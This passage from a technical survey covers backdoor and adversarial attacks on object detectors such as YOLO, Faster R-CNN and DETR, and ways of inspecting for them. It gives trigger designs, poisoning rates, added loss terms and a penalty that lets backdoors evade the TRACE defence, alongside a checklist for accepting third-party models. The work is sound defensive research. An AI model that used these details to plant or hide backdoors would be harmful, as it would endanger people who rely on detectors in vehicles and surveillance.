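Here *U* is the set of candidates without an assigned object, $\hat{C}_i$ is the objectness of candidate *i*, and $\lambda_{noobj}$ is a fixed weight. The original YOLO uses this form. YOLOv3 replaces the square with a logarithm but keeps the target of 0. In their vanishing attack, Chow and colleagues minimised the same part of the loss by changing pixels, whereas training changes the network's weights.

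A pattern that appears only where the target is 0 becomes evidence for background. If it later appears on a car, it counts against the features that identify the car and lowers the objectness of A, B and C together. Cheng and colleagues checked this by mapping the scores inside the networks. Placing a trigger on an object lowered its objectness in YOLOv3 and the score that Faster R-CNN's RPN uses to select regions.

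To rule out other causes, the tests covered only objects that were at least five times as wide and as high as the trigger and that the same detector had detected when the trigger was absent. The tests also included a clean model shown objects with the trigger on them.

| Detector | Training images with trigger | Objects hidden, backdoored model | Objects hidden, clean model |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 10% | 93.5% | 6.6% |
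| YOLOv8 | 10% | 85.9% | 2.5% |
| Faster R-CNN | 100% | 77.0% | 2.5% |
| DETR | 100% | 50.7% | 1.6% |

On YOLOv3, altering 5% of the training images hid 92.6% of objects, and altering 1% hid 43.9%. The figures for Faster R-CNN and DETR apply to a much stronger attacker who can alter every image in the training set, which few suppliers can do.

The attack doesn't require an objectness score or anchors. YOLOv8 has neither, so the trigger presumably lowers the class scores, which training also pushes towards 0 on background. In DETR, an early NMS-free detector, training teaches each slot that has no matching object to output "no object", so a trigger in the background can become associated with that output too.

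Cheng and colleagues also reversed the method to make detectors report objects that weren't there. They placed the trigger on correctly labelled hair dryers, so the network learned to associate it with hair dryers. Because hair dryers are rare in COCO, they had to alter only 0.16% of the images. A trigger in the background then caused a false hair dryer detection in 92–99% of attempts, depending on the detector.

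### A backdoor that prolongs NMS

The backdoors described so far aim to make the detector give the wrong output for particular objects. *Detector Collapse* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) presents two that disable the detector across the whole image when a trigger appears anywhere in it. The paper assumes that the attacker controls training. The attacker keeps the labels correct but adds a term to the loss that applies only to images with the trigger, which make up 10% of the training data.

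In the SPONGE version, the extra loss term rewards high objectness, high class probabilities and small boxes, so that many background candidates pass the filters. Phantom Sponges and Daedalus have similar aims but work by altering the image. A SPONGE attacker instead optimises during training and afterwards needs only the trigger.

The BLINDING version rewards low objectness everywhere and class probabilities spread evenly over the classes. An even spread lowers the highest class probability, which lowers the confidence score. For example, a box with an objectness of 0.9 and ten equally likely classes has a confidence score of only 0.09.

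The table gives mAP for images with the trigger, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

| Detector and data | No backdoor | SPONGE | BLINDING |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5s, COCO | 32.6% | 2.1% | 8.5% |
| YOLOv5s, VOC | 50.3% | 3.6% | 13.5% |
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 33.2% | 0.4% | 6.6% |
| Faster R-CNN, VOC | 46.6% | 0.6% | 11.1% |

Neither version lowered the detector's score on clean images by more than 2.6 points, so an ordinary accuracy test could easily miss the backdoor. The BLINDING results are mAP figures, which don't show how many objects disappeared.

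Zhang and colleagues also measured how long SPONGE delays the detector. These are the times per COCO image:

| Detector and device | No backdoor (ms) | SPONGE (ms) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5s, CPU | 99.3 | 691.2 | 7.0 |
| YOLOv5s, RTX 3090 | 6.3 | 137.5 | 21.8 |
| YOLOv5s, RTX 4090 | 5.1 | 114.3 | 22.4 |
| Faster R-CNN, CPU | 1,937.5 | 20,410.1 | 10.5 |
| Faster R-CNN, RTX 3090 | 94.4 | 864.2 | 9.2 |
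| Faster R-CNN, RTX 4090 | 77.0 | 753.8 | 9.8 |

The paper describes the delay as roughly a factor of 7 to 10. This appears to be based on times averaged over all three devices, so the slow CPU largely determines the result. On the GPUs, YOLOv5s took about 22 times as long.

The times cover all the processing of an image, so they don't show how much of the delay NMS caused. For YOLOv5s, NMS probably caused most of it, since the network's own workload is fixed. But SPONGE's added delay of 131 ms is surprisingly long. On the same model of GPU, the strongest attack tested by Xia and colleagues sent 19,000 boxes into NMS and added only 26 ms. Sending in all 25,200 candidates from a 640-pixel image would require only about 1.8 times as many comparisons, so the image size or the NMS code probably differed as well.

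The result for Faster R-CNN is harder to explain, because its first stage normally sends a limited number of regions to the second. A tester who suspects this kind of backdoor should therefore time each stage separately, as in the tests for slowed processing.

### Why earlier attacks looked stronger

In *BadDet+*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) retested several earlier backdoors and found that the usual measurements had missed failures. Researchers had counted a misclassification attack as successful whenever the detector reported the target class, without checking whether it still reported the original class too. NMS normally keeps both boxes because their classes differ.

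The next table shows how often this happened on COCO. FCOS is a single-stage detector without anchors, and DINO is a later relative of DETR. BadDet+ is the attack that Dunnett and colleagues propose.

| Detector | BadDet: target class reported | BadDet: original class still reported | BadDet+: target class reported | BadDet+: original class still reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 99.5% | 75.9% | 99.3% | 2.8% |
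| Faster R-CNN | 99.5% | 44.7% | 99.5% | 3.2% |
| DINO | 99.3% | 58.3% | 97.3% | 1.5% |

BadDet succeeds almost every time by the old measure, but on FCOS, three quarters of the objects kept their correct label alongside the false one. A car that brakes for pedestrians might react to the extra "person", while a system that only counts cars would still get the same count.

Some researchers had relied on mAP to measure disappearance, which it can overstate. An earlier attack by Luo and colleagues gives triggered objects a label of zero width and height. With triggers on the objects, mAP fell to 3.8% on Faster R-CNN and 4.9% on FCOS, but when Dunnett and colleagues counted objects, only 44% and 29% had disappeared. Many of the others had duplicate or phantom boxes nearby, which lower mAP without hiding anything.

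The size of the trigger also mattered. Cheng and colleagues had used the same trigger size in training and testing. In the retest of their attack on Faster R-CNN, 62% of objects disappeared with this fixed size, but only 38% did when the trigger was scaled to the object. After training with triggers of random sizes, about 62% disappeared in both tests.

Dunnett and colleagues used a dataset of traffic signs to test the effect of the trigger's position. They trained some models with the trigger at a fixed place on the sign and others with it at random places, and tested each model with the same kind of placement. Each entry gives the share of signs that disappeared, first for fixed placement and then for random placement.

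| Attack | FCOS | Faster R-CNN | DINO | YOLOv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels shrunk to zero size | 62% / 33% | 4% / 0% | 28% / 8% | 65% / 23% |
| Labels deleted | 59% / 28% | 4% / 4% | 94% / 87% | 65% / 17% |
| BadDet+ | 94% / 84% | 95% / 89% | 98% / 92% | 93% / 87% |

BadDet+ adds a penalty to the loss for every predicted box that overlaps a triggered object and still scores highly for its original class. The penalty therefore acts on all the candidates that could still lead to the object being detected, and random positions weaken the attack far less. The attacker must control training, and half the training images were poisoned in these tests.

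Chan and colleagues tested triggers in both random and fixed positions, using Faster R-CNN on VOC, and found almost no difference. Disappearance succeeded in 67.8% of cases with random positions and 67.3% with the fixed position. This contradicts Dunnett and colleagues' statement that all existing attacks were tested with the trigger in one fixed position. The triggers in the retest were smaller, between 4 and 24 pixels wide, which may explain part of the disagreement in results.

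The new measure of disappearance counts an object as gone when the detector no longer reports its original class, so a truck reported as a car would wrongly count as gone. A tester should record separately whether any box remains on the object.

### Triggers in front of a camera

A tester who pastes a trigger into an image controls its size, angle and brightness, but these vary when a camera films a physical trigger. Zhang and colleagues tested YOLOv5s with physical triggers at five angles and at five distances between one and five metres, taking 100 frames at each. A chessboard pattern activated the backdoor in 52% of frames across the angles and 35% across the distances, but never at the greatest distance. After training with generated pictures that showed a basketball in many variations, a real basketball activated the backdoor in 76% of frames across the angles and 75% across the distances,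 and in 41% at the greatest distance.

BadDet+ was also less effective with physical triggers. Dunnett and colleagues tested the models from the traffic-sign test on photographs of signs with real triggers attached. With fixed trigger positions, 60–66% of signs disappeared on FCOS, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv5 and 85% on DINO, compared with 93–98% for digital triggers.

In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) trained a DETR model to respond to a mug, photographed from many sides and inserted at different sizes and positions. They compared it with BadNets, an older method that always uses the same patch in the same corner. With the trigger in that corner, both attacks made objects disappear in about 97% of cases. When they moved the trigger step by step across the image, the average fell to 16% for BadNets and 91% for the mug. Testing only at the training position can therefore overstate an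 attack's average success rate by a factor of six. They inserted the mug digitally in these tests, so the figures don't show how well a real mug would work in front of a camera.

*CIS-BA* (Zhao, Lang and colleagues, 2025) uses an arrangement of ordinary objects, a person under an umbrella, as its trigger. The attacker only has to find training images that already show this arrangement and delete the person's label, without altering the images themselves. COCO contains 1,779 such images, or 1.5% of the training set.

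On six videos with different lighting, angles and distances, the person disappeared from 99.7% of frames with YOLOv3 and 98.8% with YOLOv8. On three more videos with varying umbrella positions, the averages were 95.4% and 95.9%. When the umbrella was outside the defined position, the person disappeared from only 0.5% and 1.6% of frames, so the detectors were responding to the umbrella's position rather than just missing people.

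Zhao and colleagues also looked at the scores inside YOLOv3. The person under the umbrella had a low score in the grid of 40 by 40 cells, but the finer grid of 80 by 80 didn't show the effect. They suggest that the finer grid's cells each cover too little of the image to include both the person and the umbrella. If so, the backdoor could fail to hide people small enough for the finer grid to detect. In one video with distances of up to 17 metres, the person still disappeared from 98% of frames, so any such distance limit may lie further away.

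The high rates come from nine videos that the researchers recorded themselves, with few people and umbrellas. Neighbouring frames in a video are nearly identical, so the 17,100 frames provide far less evidence than the same number of independent images would.

### Whether poisoned data is enough

Dunnett and colleagues conclude that an attacker cannot reliably plant a disappearance backdoor by poisoning data alone, and must also change the training loss. When they poisoned a larger share of the data in the attack by Luo and colleagues, the success rate rose only modestly and accuracy on clean images fell.

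Their own results don't support this for every detector. On DINO, deleting labels hid 94% of traffic signs at fixed positions and 87% at random ones, and clean mAP fell by about three points. On COCO, the same method hid 97% of objects, but clean mAP fell from 50.4% to 38.0%, which a user would probably notice. For misclassification on YOLOv5, BadDet with poisoned data alone did better than BadDet+. At fixed positions, it produced the target class for 97% of signs, compared with 92% for BadDet+, and left the original class on 3%, compared with 8%.

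The umbrella attack is further evidence against a general rule, despite the small number of videos. It targets only people, and its trigger is much larger than the patches in the retest. Either difference could make the backdoor easier to learn. The results suggest that poisoned data often fails with small patches meant to hide any kind of object, but can succeed with a more prominent trigger or a susceptible detector.

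A project's exposure therefore depends on which part of the work it leaves to others:

| Attack | What the attacker changes | Training images poisoned | Possible point of entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | labels | 1.5% | labelling contractor |
| Cheng and colleagues | images | 10% (YOLO), 100% (others) | image supplier |
| Chan and colleagues | images and labels | 10–30% | public dataset |
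| Zhang and colleagues | images and loss | 10% | training service, downloaded weights |
| Dunnett and colleagues | images, labels and loss | 50% | training service, downloaded weights |
| Liu and colleagues | entire training process | 30–70% | downloaded weights |

A poisoning rate of 50% would be a serious obstacle for someone who supplies part of a dataset, but it hardly matters to someone who trains the model and hands over only the weights, because the user never sees the training images. Checking every image and label therefore protects a team only against poison in its own data. A team that starts from downloaded weights, as most YOLO projects do, also has to examine the model.

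## Inspecting a detector for a backdoor

A detector with a backdoor passes ordinary accuracy tests, and the inspector doesn't know which trigger to try. Inspection methods therefore look for side effects of the backdoor, and the choice between them depends on what the inspector can access. DistScan needs the scored boxes from just before NMS. ODSCAN needs the weights, and module inconsistency analysis needs the outputs of both stages of a two-stage detector. TRACE and ODPure need only the incoming images and the detector's final boxes.

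### Counting classes before NMS

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind Daedalus, introduced DistScan in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*. They observed that a clean detector's candidate boxes roughly follow the class frequencies of its training data. If 60% of the labelled objects were cars, about 60% of the boxes should be cars. Training a backdoor into the detector changes these proportions, even on images without the trigger. A backdoor that makes the detector label other objects as people raises the share of "person" boxes, and one that makes it miss people lowers that share. SPONGE and BLINDING, the two backdoors from *Detector Collapse*, shift the shares of many classes at once.

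The method has five steps:

1. Choose clean images. For YOLOv5 these are random whole images. For Faster R-CNN they are crops of single objects, resized to a common size, with ten objects per class.
2. Run the detector and save its pre-NMS predictions.
3. Drop every box with a score below 0.0005.
4. Count the remaining boxes by class and divide by the total.
5. Measure how far these shares are from the training frequencies, and flag the model if the distance exceeds a cut-off.

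The distance is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If $P_c$ is the share of class *c* among the boxes, $R_c$ its share in the training data and $M_c$ the average of the two, then

$$\mathrm{JS}(P, R) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_c P_c \log_2\frac{P_c}{M_c} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_c R_c \log_2\frac{R_c}{M_c}$$

It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no class in common. Here is an invented example with three classes:

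| | Car | Person | Bicycle | Divergence from training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 60% | 30% | 10% | |
| Clean detector | 58% | 31% | 11% | 0.00035 |
| Backdoored detector | 40% | 50% | 10% | 0.033 |

For the backdoored detector, the averages $M_c$ are 50%, 40% and 10%. The first sum is 0.0322 and the second is 0.0333, which gives a value of 0.033, more than 90 times the clean detector's. Any cut-off between these two detectors' values would separate them.

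The calculation uses only proportions, so a detector that proposed ten times as many boxes in the ratio 60 to 30 to 10 would still have a divergence of 0. An inspector should therefore also record the total number of boxes.

### How far to trust DistScan's 97%

Wang and colleagues tested 288 detectors. For each combination of two architectures and two datasets, they trained 18 clean models and 18 with each of three backdoors: SPONGE, BLINDING and BadDet's global misclassification attack. All three are scene-level, meaning that one trigger affects the whole image. The table gives the percentage of models that DistScan judged correctly.

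| Backdoor | YOLOv5, VOC | YOLOv5, COCO | Faster R-CNN, VOC | Faster R-CNN, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPONGE | 100 | 100 | 97.2 | 91.7 |
| BLINDING | 100 | 97.2 | 100 | 94.4 |
| Global misclassification | 100 | 91.7 | 91.7 | 100 |

The average is 96.99%. Each entry covers 36 models, so one wrong verdict costs 2.8 points.

This average is a best case, because Wang and colleagues chose the cut-off that gave the highest accuracy on the models they were judging. They also seem to have chosen a separate cut-off for each backdoor, which an inspector couldn't do without knowing which backdoor to look for. With YOLOv5 on COCO, the false alarm rate is 5.6% in the BLINDING comparison and 0% in the other two, although all three use the same 18 clean models. A single cut-off would probably have given the same rate in all three.

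AUROC is a fairer measure because it doesn't depend on a cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. DistScan's AUROC was between 0.91 and 1.00 in all twelve settings, so the shift in class frequencies is a strong signal for these backdoors.

In an appendix, Wang and colleagues also test a cut-off chosen from clean models alone, the only version an inspector can use in practice. The inspector still needs several detectors known to be clean, preferably with the same architecture and training data. If the cut-off is the highest divergence among *n* such models, the chance that another clean model exceeds it is 1/(*n* + 1), or about 5% with 18 reference models.

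The main test also left out weak backdoors, because Wang and colleagues kept a backdoored model only if the trigger cut its mAP at an IoU of 0.5 to below 5%. This rule would have excluded the BLINDING models in *Detector Collapse*. Their mAP with the trigger was 6.6–13.5% averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, and mAP at 0.5 alone cannot be lower than that average. On a further 360 models, which added YOLOv8, DETR and backdoors aimed at particular objects, DistScan's mean AUROC was 0.87. That is probably a better guide than 97% to how well DistScan would detect an unknown backdoor.

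On Faster R-CNN, the result also depends heavily on the settings. Raising the minimum score from 0.0005 to 0.001 reduced average accuracy on COCO from 95.4% to 67.6%. On VOC, using whole images instead of crops reduced average accuracy from 96.3% to 67.6%. Both changes affected YOLOv5 much less.

Finally, the inspector has to know the training frequencies. They are public for COCO, but the supplier of a private model could state frequencies that match its shifted output. Counting the labels is also unreliable if the dataset is poisoned. If an attacker relabels every object in 30% of the images as "person", the label counts in the three-class example become 42% cars, 51% people and 7% bicycles. The backdoored detector's divergence falls from 0.033 to 0.002 when measured against these counts.

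### Reconstructing the trigger from the weights

An inspector with the weights can search for the trigger itself. This method, trigger inversion, works backwards to a pattern that activates the backdoor. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, calls it arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions. It takes far more computation than a statistical analysis of the weights, which is fast because it doesn't run the model. But the statistical analysis works best on small models and needs reference models for comparison.

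ODSCAN is a trigger inversion method for object detectors. It takes a victim class and a target class, such as "car" and "person", and puts a patch on clean images of cars. It then uses the network's gradients to adjust the patch until the detector reports people. COCO's 80 classes give 6,320 ordered pairs, so ODSCAN first narrows the search by assuming that a trigger acts locally and turns one particular class into another.

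Finding a patch that works does not prove that anyone planted a backdoor. Reese and colleagues found that models can develop "natural trojans" by learning false shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grass. Adversarial patches also hide people from clean detectors. The inspector therefore needs to run the same search on clean models and check whether a noticeably smaller or simpler patch is enough to fool the suspect model. A natural trojan is still worth knowing about because an attacker could exploit it.

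In the DistScan tests, ODSCAN judged all 288 models clean, so its accuracy was 50% in each setting. Wang and colleagues point out that its assumptions don't fit scene-level backdoors. BLINDING has no particular victim class, and SPONGE has no particular target class. ODSCAN also searches for a patch of a single colour, but a trigger may be a chessboard pattern. Extending the search from 30 to 100 iterations made no difference. On the further 360 models, which included backdoors aimed at particular objects, its mean AUROC was 0.58, slightly better than guessing. A clean result from ODSCAN is therefore weak evidence against a local, patch-like trigger and almost no evidence against a scene-level one.

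### Comparing the two stages

In a two-stage detector, the region proposal network (RPN) and the classifier make separate predictions about each region. Zhang, Liang and Li (2024), in *Towards Robust Object Detection*, look for disagreement between these predictions. If an attacker has altered only the classifier, the RPN may still select a region correctly while the classifier gives it the wrong class. The method averages this disagreement over all regions and flags the model if the average is too high. They tested it on Faster R-CNN with and without a feature pyramid, Mask R-CNN and Double-Head R-CNN. The method doesn't work on YOLO models, which have no separate first stage.

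Scene-level backdoors can corrupt both parts at once, which removes the disagreement between them. In the DistScan tests, the method's AUROC on Faster R-CNN ranged from 0.91 for global misclassification on VOC to 0.00 for SPONGE on both datasets.

An AUROC of 0.00 means that practically every SPONGE model showed less disagreement than every clean model, so the method separated the two groups almost perfectly, but in the opposite direction from the expected one. An inspector with clean reference models could therefore flag unusually low values as well as unusually high ones. This would probably have caught the SPONGE models, but it would not have helped with global misclassification on COCO, where the AUROC was 0.40.

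### Checking images as they arrive

Some users can only send images to a detector and read the final boxes, for instance when it runs on a supplier's server. They can't examine the model, but they can check whether a particular image contains a trigger. TRACE, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models*, does this with two tests. (The lead author also led *Detector Collapse*.)

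The first test checks for phantom boxes and false classes. TRACE blends about 30 backgrounds faintly into the image and records how much each object's confidence score varies. A real banana's score changes because it depends partly on the plants around the banana, while the score of a detection caused by a trigger stays nearly constant because it depends almost entirely on the trigger. Stop signs and other objects of uniform appearance also have very stable scores, so TRACE compares the objects with stable scores to reference pictures of their class and ignores those that match.

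A hidden object has no score to measure, so TRACE's second test probes the image by pasting a small picture of a stop sign at random positions over about 50 rounds. In a clean image, the detector finds the sign almost everywhere. Near a trigger that hides objects, the sign's score drops sharply, but it recovers when the sign covers the trigger completely. Objects that appear when the sign covers a certain spot also suggest a trigger. TRACE combines the two results into one score per image.

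The table gives the AUROC for separating images with a trigger from images without one, using YOLOv5 on COCO. Detector Cleanse is an earlier method from *BadDet*.

| Backdoor | TRACE | Detector Cleanse |
|---|---|---|
| Generated object | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Disappearance | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Regional misclassification | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| Global misclassification | 0.92 | 0.61 |
| Detector Collapse, disappearance version | 0.97 | 0.73 |
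| Ordinary features as trigger | 0.82 | 0.66 |

TRACE did worst on the last row, where the trigger is ordinary image content. Its AUROC for that backdoor was between 0.75 and 0.85 across all the detectors and datasets that Zhang and colleagues tested. Triggers of this kind, such as a person under an umbrella, are also the ones an attacker can plant without editing any images.

With these settings, TRACE runs the detector about 80 times per image. At 15 ms a run, that takes 1.2 seconds, far too long for a camera that delivers an image every 33 ms. When triggers are rare, most alarms would also be false. If the cut-off catches 85% of triggers with a false alarm rate of 10%, and 10 of 100,000 images contain a trigger, the operator would receive about 10,000 false alarms and 8 or 9 real ones. TRACE is therefore better suited to a small set of images that are already suspicious, such as those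 taken shortly before an accident.

Zhang and colleagues also tested TRACE against an attacker who knows the method and controls training. The attacker adds a penalty to the loss so that both tests give similar results for images with and without the trigger. A heavier penalty makes the backdoor harder to detect but less reliable.

| Penalty weight | Generated object: AUROC / attack success | Disappearance: AUROC / attack success | Regional misclassification: AUROC / attack success |
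|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.94 / 98% | 0.85 / 89% | 0.93 / 95% |
| 0.00005 | 0.88 / 94% | 0.79 / 84% | 0.89 / 93% |
| 0.0001 | 0.75 / 84% | 0.58 / 75% | 0.70 / 81% |
| 0.0005 | 0.62 / 73% | 0.59 / 58% | 0.61 / 68% |

In the disappearance column, at a weight of 0.0001, the trigger still hides objects in 75% of attempts, while TRACE does little better than guessing. Many attackers would accept that success rate in exchange for evading TRACE, so the result doesn't support the paper's conclusion that TRACE is robust because evading it makes attacks much less successful.

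### Removing the trigger from the image

TRACE can only flag an image, which the operator then has to discard. *ODPure* (Zeng, Duan and colleagues, 2026) is designed to recover the correct detections instead. It makes 45 damaged copies of each image, using 15 kinds of damage (such as blur, noise and artificial snow) at three strengths. A diffusion model, a type of network that generates images, then restores each copy. The detector runs on all 45 restored copies, and ODPure groups the resulting boxes by class and position. It discards groups with fewer than about ten boxes and keeps the highest-scoring box from each remaining group.

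The idea is that a trigger is fragile in an uneven way. Blur may destroy it while a change of contrast leaves it intact, so a phantom box appears in some copies and not in others, whereas a real object degrades gradually and survives in most. These are the results for YOLOv5 on COCO with a chessboard trigger:

| Backdoor | Attack success before | Attack success after | mAP before | mAP after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
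| Misclassification | 94.6% | 1.5% | 0.4% | 52.0% |
| Disappearance | 99.9% | 25.4% | 52.4% | 54.1% |
| Generated object | 99.8% | 0.0% | 52.8% | 54.4% |

ODPure removed all the phantom boxes, but a quarter of the hidden objects stayed hidden. The grouping rule may explain part of the difference, because ODPure only has to keep a phantom box out of enough copies, while a hidden object must reappear in roughly ten of them. mAP is again a poor measure here, since it was almost as high before the defence as after it.

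Zeng and colleagues then tried triggers chosen to survive the process. A picture of a Poké Ball, which the diffusion model might restore as a real object, still succeeded in 7–46% of cases, depending on the detector, dataset and backdoor. A plain white square did better because blur and noise hardly change it. On COCO with YOLOv5, it succeeded in 56–62% of cases. The paper says that ODPure reduces the success of plain-coloured triggers by over 60%, but the results in its supplement show relative reductions of only 22–56%.

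ODPure takes about 15 seconds per image on an RTX 3090, and the diffusion model takes up nearly all of that time. Zeng and colleagues suggest using ODPure for offline audits and for cleaning datasets. An inspector could also run the detector on stored images with and without ODPure and look for objects that appear in only one of the two outputs.

### Accepting a third-party model

Someone who receives a detector from outside can start with the cheap checks, which also produce the reference values that the later ones need:

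1. **Establish the origin.** Download the file from its original publisher, compare its checksum with the published one, and ask who trained it and on what data. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, recommend such provenance checks because tampering with the weights may leave no trace in the training data.
2. **Record normal behaviour.** Run the model on clean images from the place of deployment at the deployed settings. Save the recall for each class, the number of boxes before and after NMS, and the time of each stage.
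3. **Try likely triggers.** Add chessboards, plain squares and everyday objects at several sizes and positions, on objects and in the background. Compare the results with step 2 and with a grey square of the same size. For each object, note whether any box remains and which classes it has.
4. **Compare class frequencies.** Run DistScan with a cut-off from clean reference models, and obtain the training frequencies from someone other than the supplier if possible.
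5. **Examine the inside.** If the weights are available, run ODSCAN on the suspect and on the reference models. For a two-stage detector, also measure the disagreement between the stages, and investigate both high and low values.
6. **Keep checking after acceptance.** Store a sample of incoming images and every image connected with an incident, and examine them with TRACE or ODPure.

Steps 4 and 5 need a positive control. The inspector can plant a harmless backdoor in one of the reference models and confirm that the checks find it. Without this control, a model may pass only because the settings were wrong, as with the Faster R-CNN results above.

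| Check | What a pass shows | How an informed attacker might respond |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | the file is the one that the publisher released | compromise the publisher or its training data |
| Normal behaviour | the model works on clean images | nothing, since backdoors already pass |
| Likely triggers | none of the tested patterns activates a backdoor | choose an unusual trigger or arrangement |
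| DistScan | class proportions on clean images look normal | penalise any shift during training, or misstate the frequencies |
| ODSCAN | the search found no simple local patch | use a patterned or scene-level trigger |
| Stage disagreement | the two stages agree about as often as in clean models | alter both stages together |
| TRACE | this image shows no typical sign of a trigger | train the backdoor to pass both tests |
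| ODPure | the detections survive damage and restoration | use a plain-coloured trigger |

A failed check is a reason to investigate a model before rejecting it. If three independent checks each flag 5% of clean models, about 14% of clean models will fail at least one. If the investigation supports the suspicion, retraining from a trusted source is the safest course. Reese and colleagues consider completely removing a backdoor an unsolved problem, because part of it may remain after a repair.

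A passing result also applies only to the file as it was during the inspection. Abbasi and colleagues describe models that an attacker has prepared to appear clean until a single flipped bit in memory activates a backdoor. Rechecking the file's checksum before loading it would not reveal a bit that flips later.

Abbasi and colleagues call for testing defences against attackers who know about them, but few such tests exist for detectors. The main DistScan paper reports none, although an attacker who controls training could add a penalty on the class frequencies, similar to the one that weakened TRACE. Zeng and colleagues changed only the trigger and did not train a backdoor to survive ODPure. Dunnett and colleagues did not test TRACE or pruning-based repairs against BadDet+, and the DistScan experiments did not include it. It is also unknown how much success an attacker would have to give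 up to pass several of these checks at once.

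## Comparing single-stage, two-stage and NMS-free detectors

A team that rejects a suspect model, or hasn't chosen one yet, can also choose a different kind of detector. The designs differ in how many candidate boxes they produce and how they discard them, which affects how well each attack works. The table assumes 640-pixel images for the YOLO models and RT-DETR, the Ultralytics default `max_det` of 300, and a Faster R-CNN that classifies 300 regions per image.

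| Design | Candidate boxes | Where scores are filtered | NMS passes | Limit on boxes passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-stage with anchors (YOLOv5) | 25,200 | confidence threshold | 1 | 300, after NMS |
| Single-stage without anchors (YOLOv8) | 8,400 | confidence threshold | 1 | 300, after NMS |
| Two-stage (Faster R-CNN) | about 21,600 | RPN ranking, then confidence threshold | 2 | 6,000 into the first NMS, 300 regions to the classifier |
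| NMS-free with a dense grid (YOLOv10, YOLO26) | 8,400 | confidence threshold | 0 | 300 |
| NMS-free with slots (RT-DETR) | 300 | confidence threshold | 0 | 300 |

The RPN in this version of Faster R-CNN has no fixed score threshold. It keeps the 6,000 highest-scoring anchors, however low their scores are. If a perturbation cuts a car's objectness to 0.1 on a nearly empty road, the car may still rank among the best 300 regions and reach the classifier. On YOLOv3, the same objectness would hide the car at the usual threshold of 0.25.

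### Attacks on region proposals

In a single-stage detector, the candidates that can cover an object are the same for every image. The classifier of a two-stage detector sees only the regions that the RPN selects for the image at hand, which researchers call proposals. If *K* is the set of candidates that cover an object, $P(x)$ the set of proposals for image *x*, $s_i$ the classifier's score for proposal *i* and *T* the confidence threshold, the object is hidden when

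$$\max_{i \in K \cap P(x)} s_i < T$$

An attacker can lower the scores or keep the covering boxes out of the proposal set $P(x)$. But every change to the pixels can also change $P(x)$, so new proposals may replace the ones the attacker has dealt with.

Suppose the RPN gives the boxes in the five-box example the scores listed there and uses an NMS threshold of 0.70. NMS then keeps A and removes the lower-scoring B, because their IoU is 0.82. It also keeps C, whose IoU with A is only 0.67. An attacker who works from these proposals changes the image until the classifier no longer recognises the object in A or C. If the same change pushes A's RPN score below B's, NMS keeps B and removes A. The classifier then receives a box that the attacker never considered, and may recognise the object in it.

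Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017) ran into this problem with Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), their attack in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*. They solved it by raising the RPN's NMS threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 while computing the perturbation, which increased the average number of proposals from about 300 to about 3,000. In the example, A, B and C would then all be targets. At 0.90, NMS removes a box only if it nearly coincides with one it keeps. If the two boxes are the same size and one is shifted sideways, NMS removes one only when the shift is at most 5% of their width, compared with 18% at 0.70. Any replacement is therefore likely to lie very close to a box the attack has already covered.

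From the dense set, DAG keeps the proposals that overlap a labelled object by more than 0.1 and have a score above 0.1 for its class. It assigns each one a wrong class and minimises

$$L = \sum_{n \in \mathcal{T}} \left[ f_{l_n}(x) - f_{l'_n}(x) \right]$$

where $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of proposals that the classifier still gets right, $f_{l_n}$ is the network's output for the correct class and $f_{l'_n}$ its output for the wrong one. A proposal drops out of the sum once the classifier mislabels it.

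On PASCAL VOC, DAG reduced the mAP of four Faster R-CNN models from 59–72% to 2–6%. Xie and colleagues also tested the perturbation with its rows and columns shuffled, which lowered mAP by less than half a point, so the pattern matters, not just its strength. The attack grew stronger as they included more proposals. The wrong class is usually another kind of object, so the low mAP mostly reflects wrong labels, and many objects may still have been boxed.

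DAG misleads the classifier. Li, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Adversarial Perturbation on Deep Proposal-based Models*, attacked the RPN instead. Their method, RAP, minimises

$$L = \sum_j z_j \left( \log s_j + \lVert \Delta_j - \tau \rVert^2 \right)$$

Here $s_j$ is the RPN's score for proposal *j*, $\Delta_j$ holds the four adjustments that turn its anchor into a box, and τ is a very large target for those adjustments. The variable $z_j$ is 1 if proposal *j* scores above 0.4 and overlaps an object by more than 0.1, and 0 otherwise.

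The first term lowers the scores, but this may not be enough to eliminate proposals when the RPN ranks its anchors. The attack stops counting a proposal once its score drops to 0.4, and a proposal with that score could easily remain among the best 300. The second term distorts the boxes, so the regions that reach the classifier no longer fit the objects. If the published settings apply as written, the second term has most of the effect, because with τ at 100,000 its slope is about 200,000 for each adjustment, while the slope of the logarithm is at most 2.5.

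On 3,000 COCO images, RAP reduced the mAP of Faster R-CNN with a VGG16 backbone from 59.2% to 5.1% at an IoU of 0.5. Random noise reduced it only slightly, to 58.7%.

### Attacks with printed patterns

ShapeShifter (2018) uses printed stop signs to mislead Faster R-CNN. According to Huang, Gao and colleagues (2019) in *Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors*, the attack targets the classifier and averages its objective over many simulated distances and viewing angles, so that the sign fools the detector from more than one position. They consider it limited to flat, rigid objects, and each pattern is made for one object.

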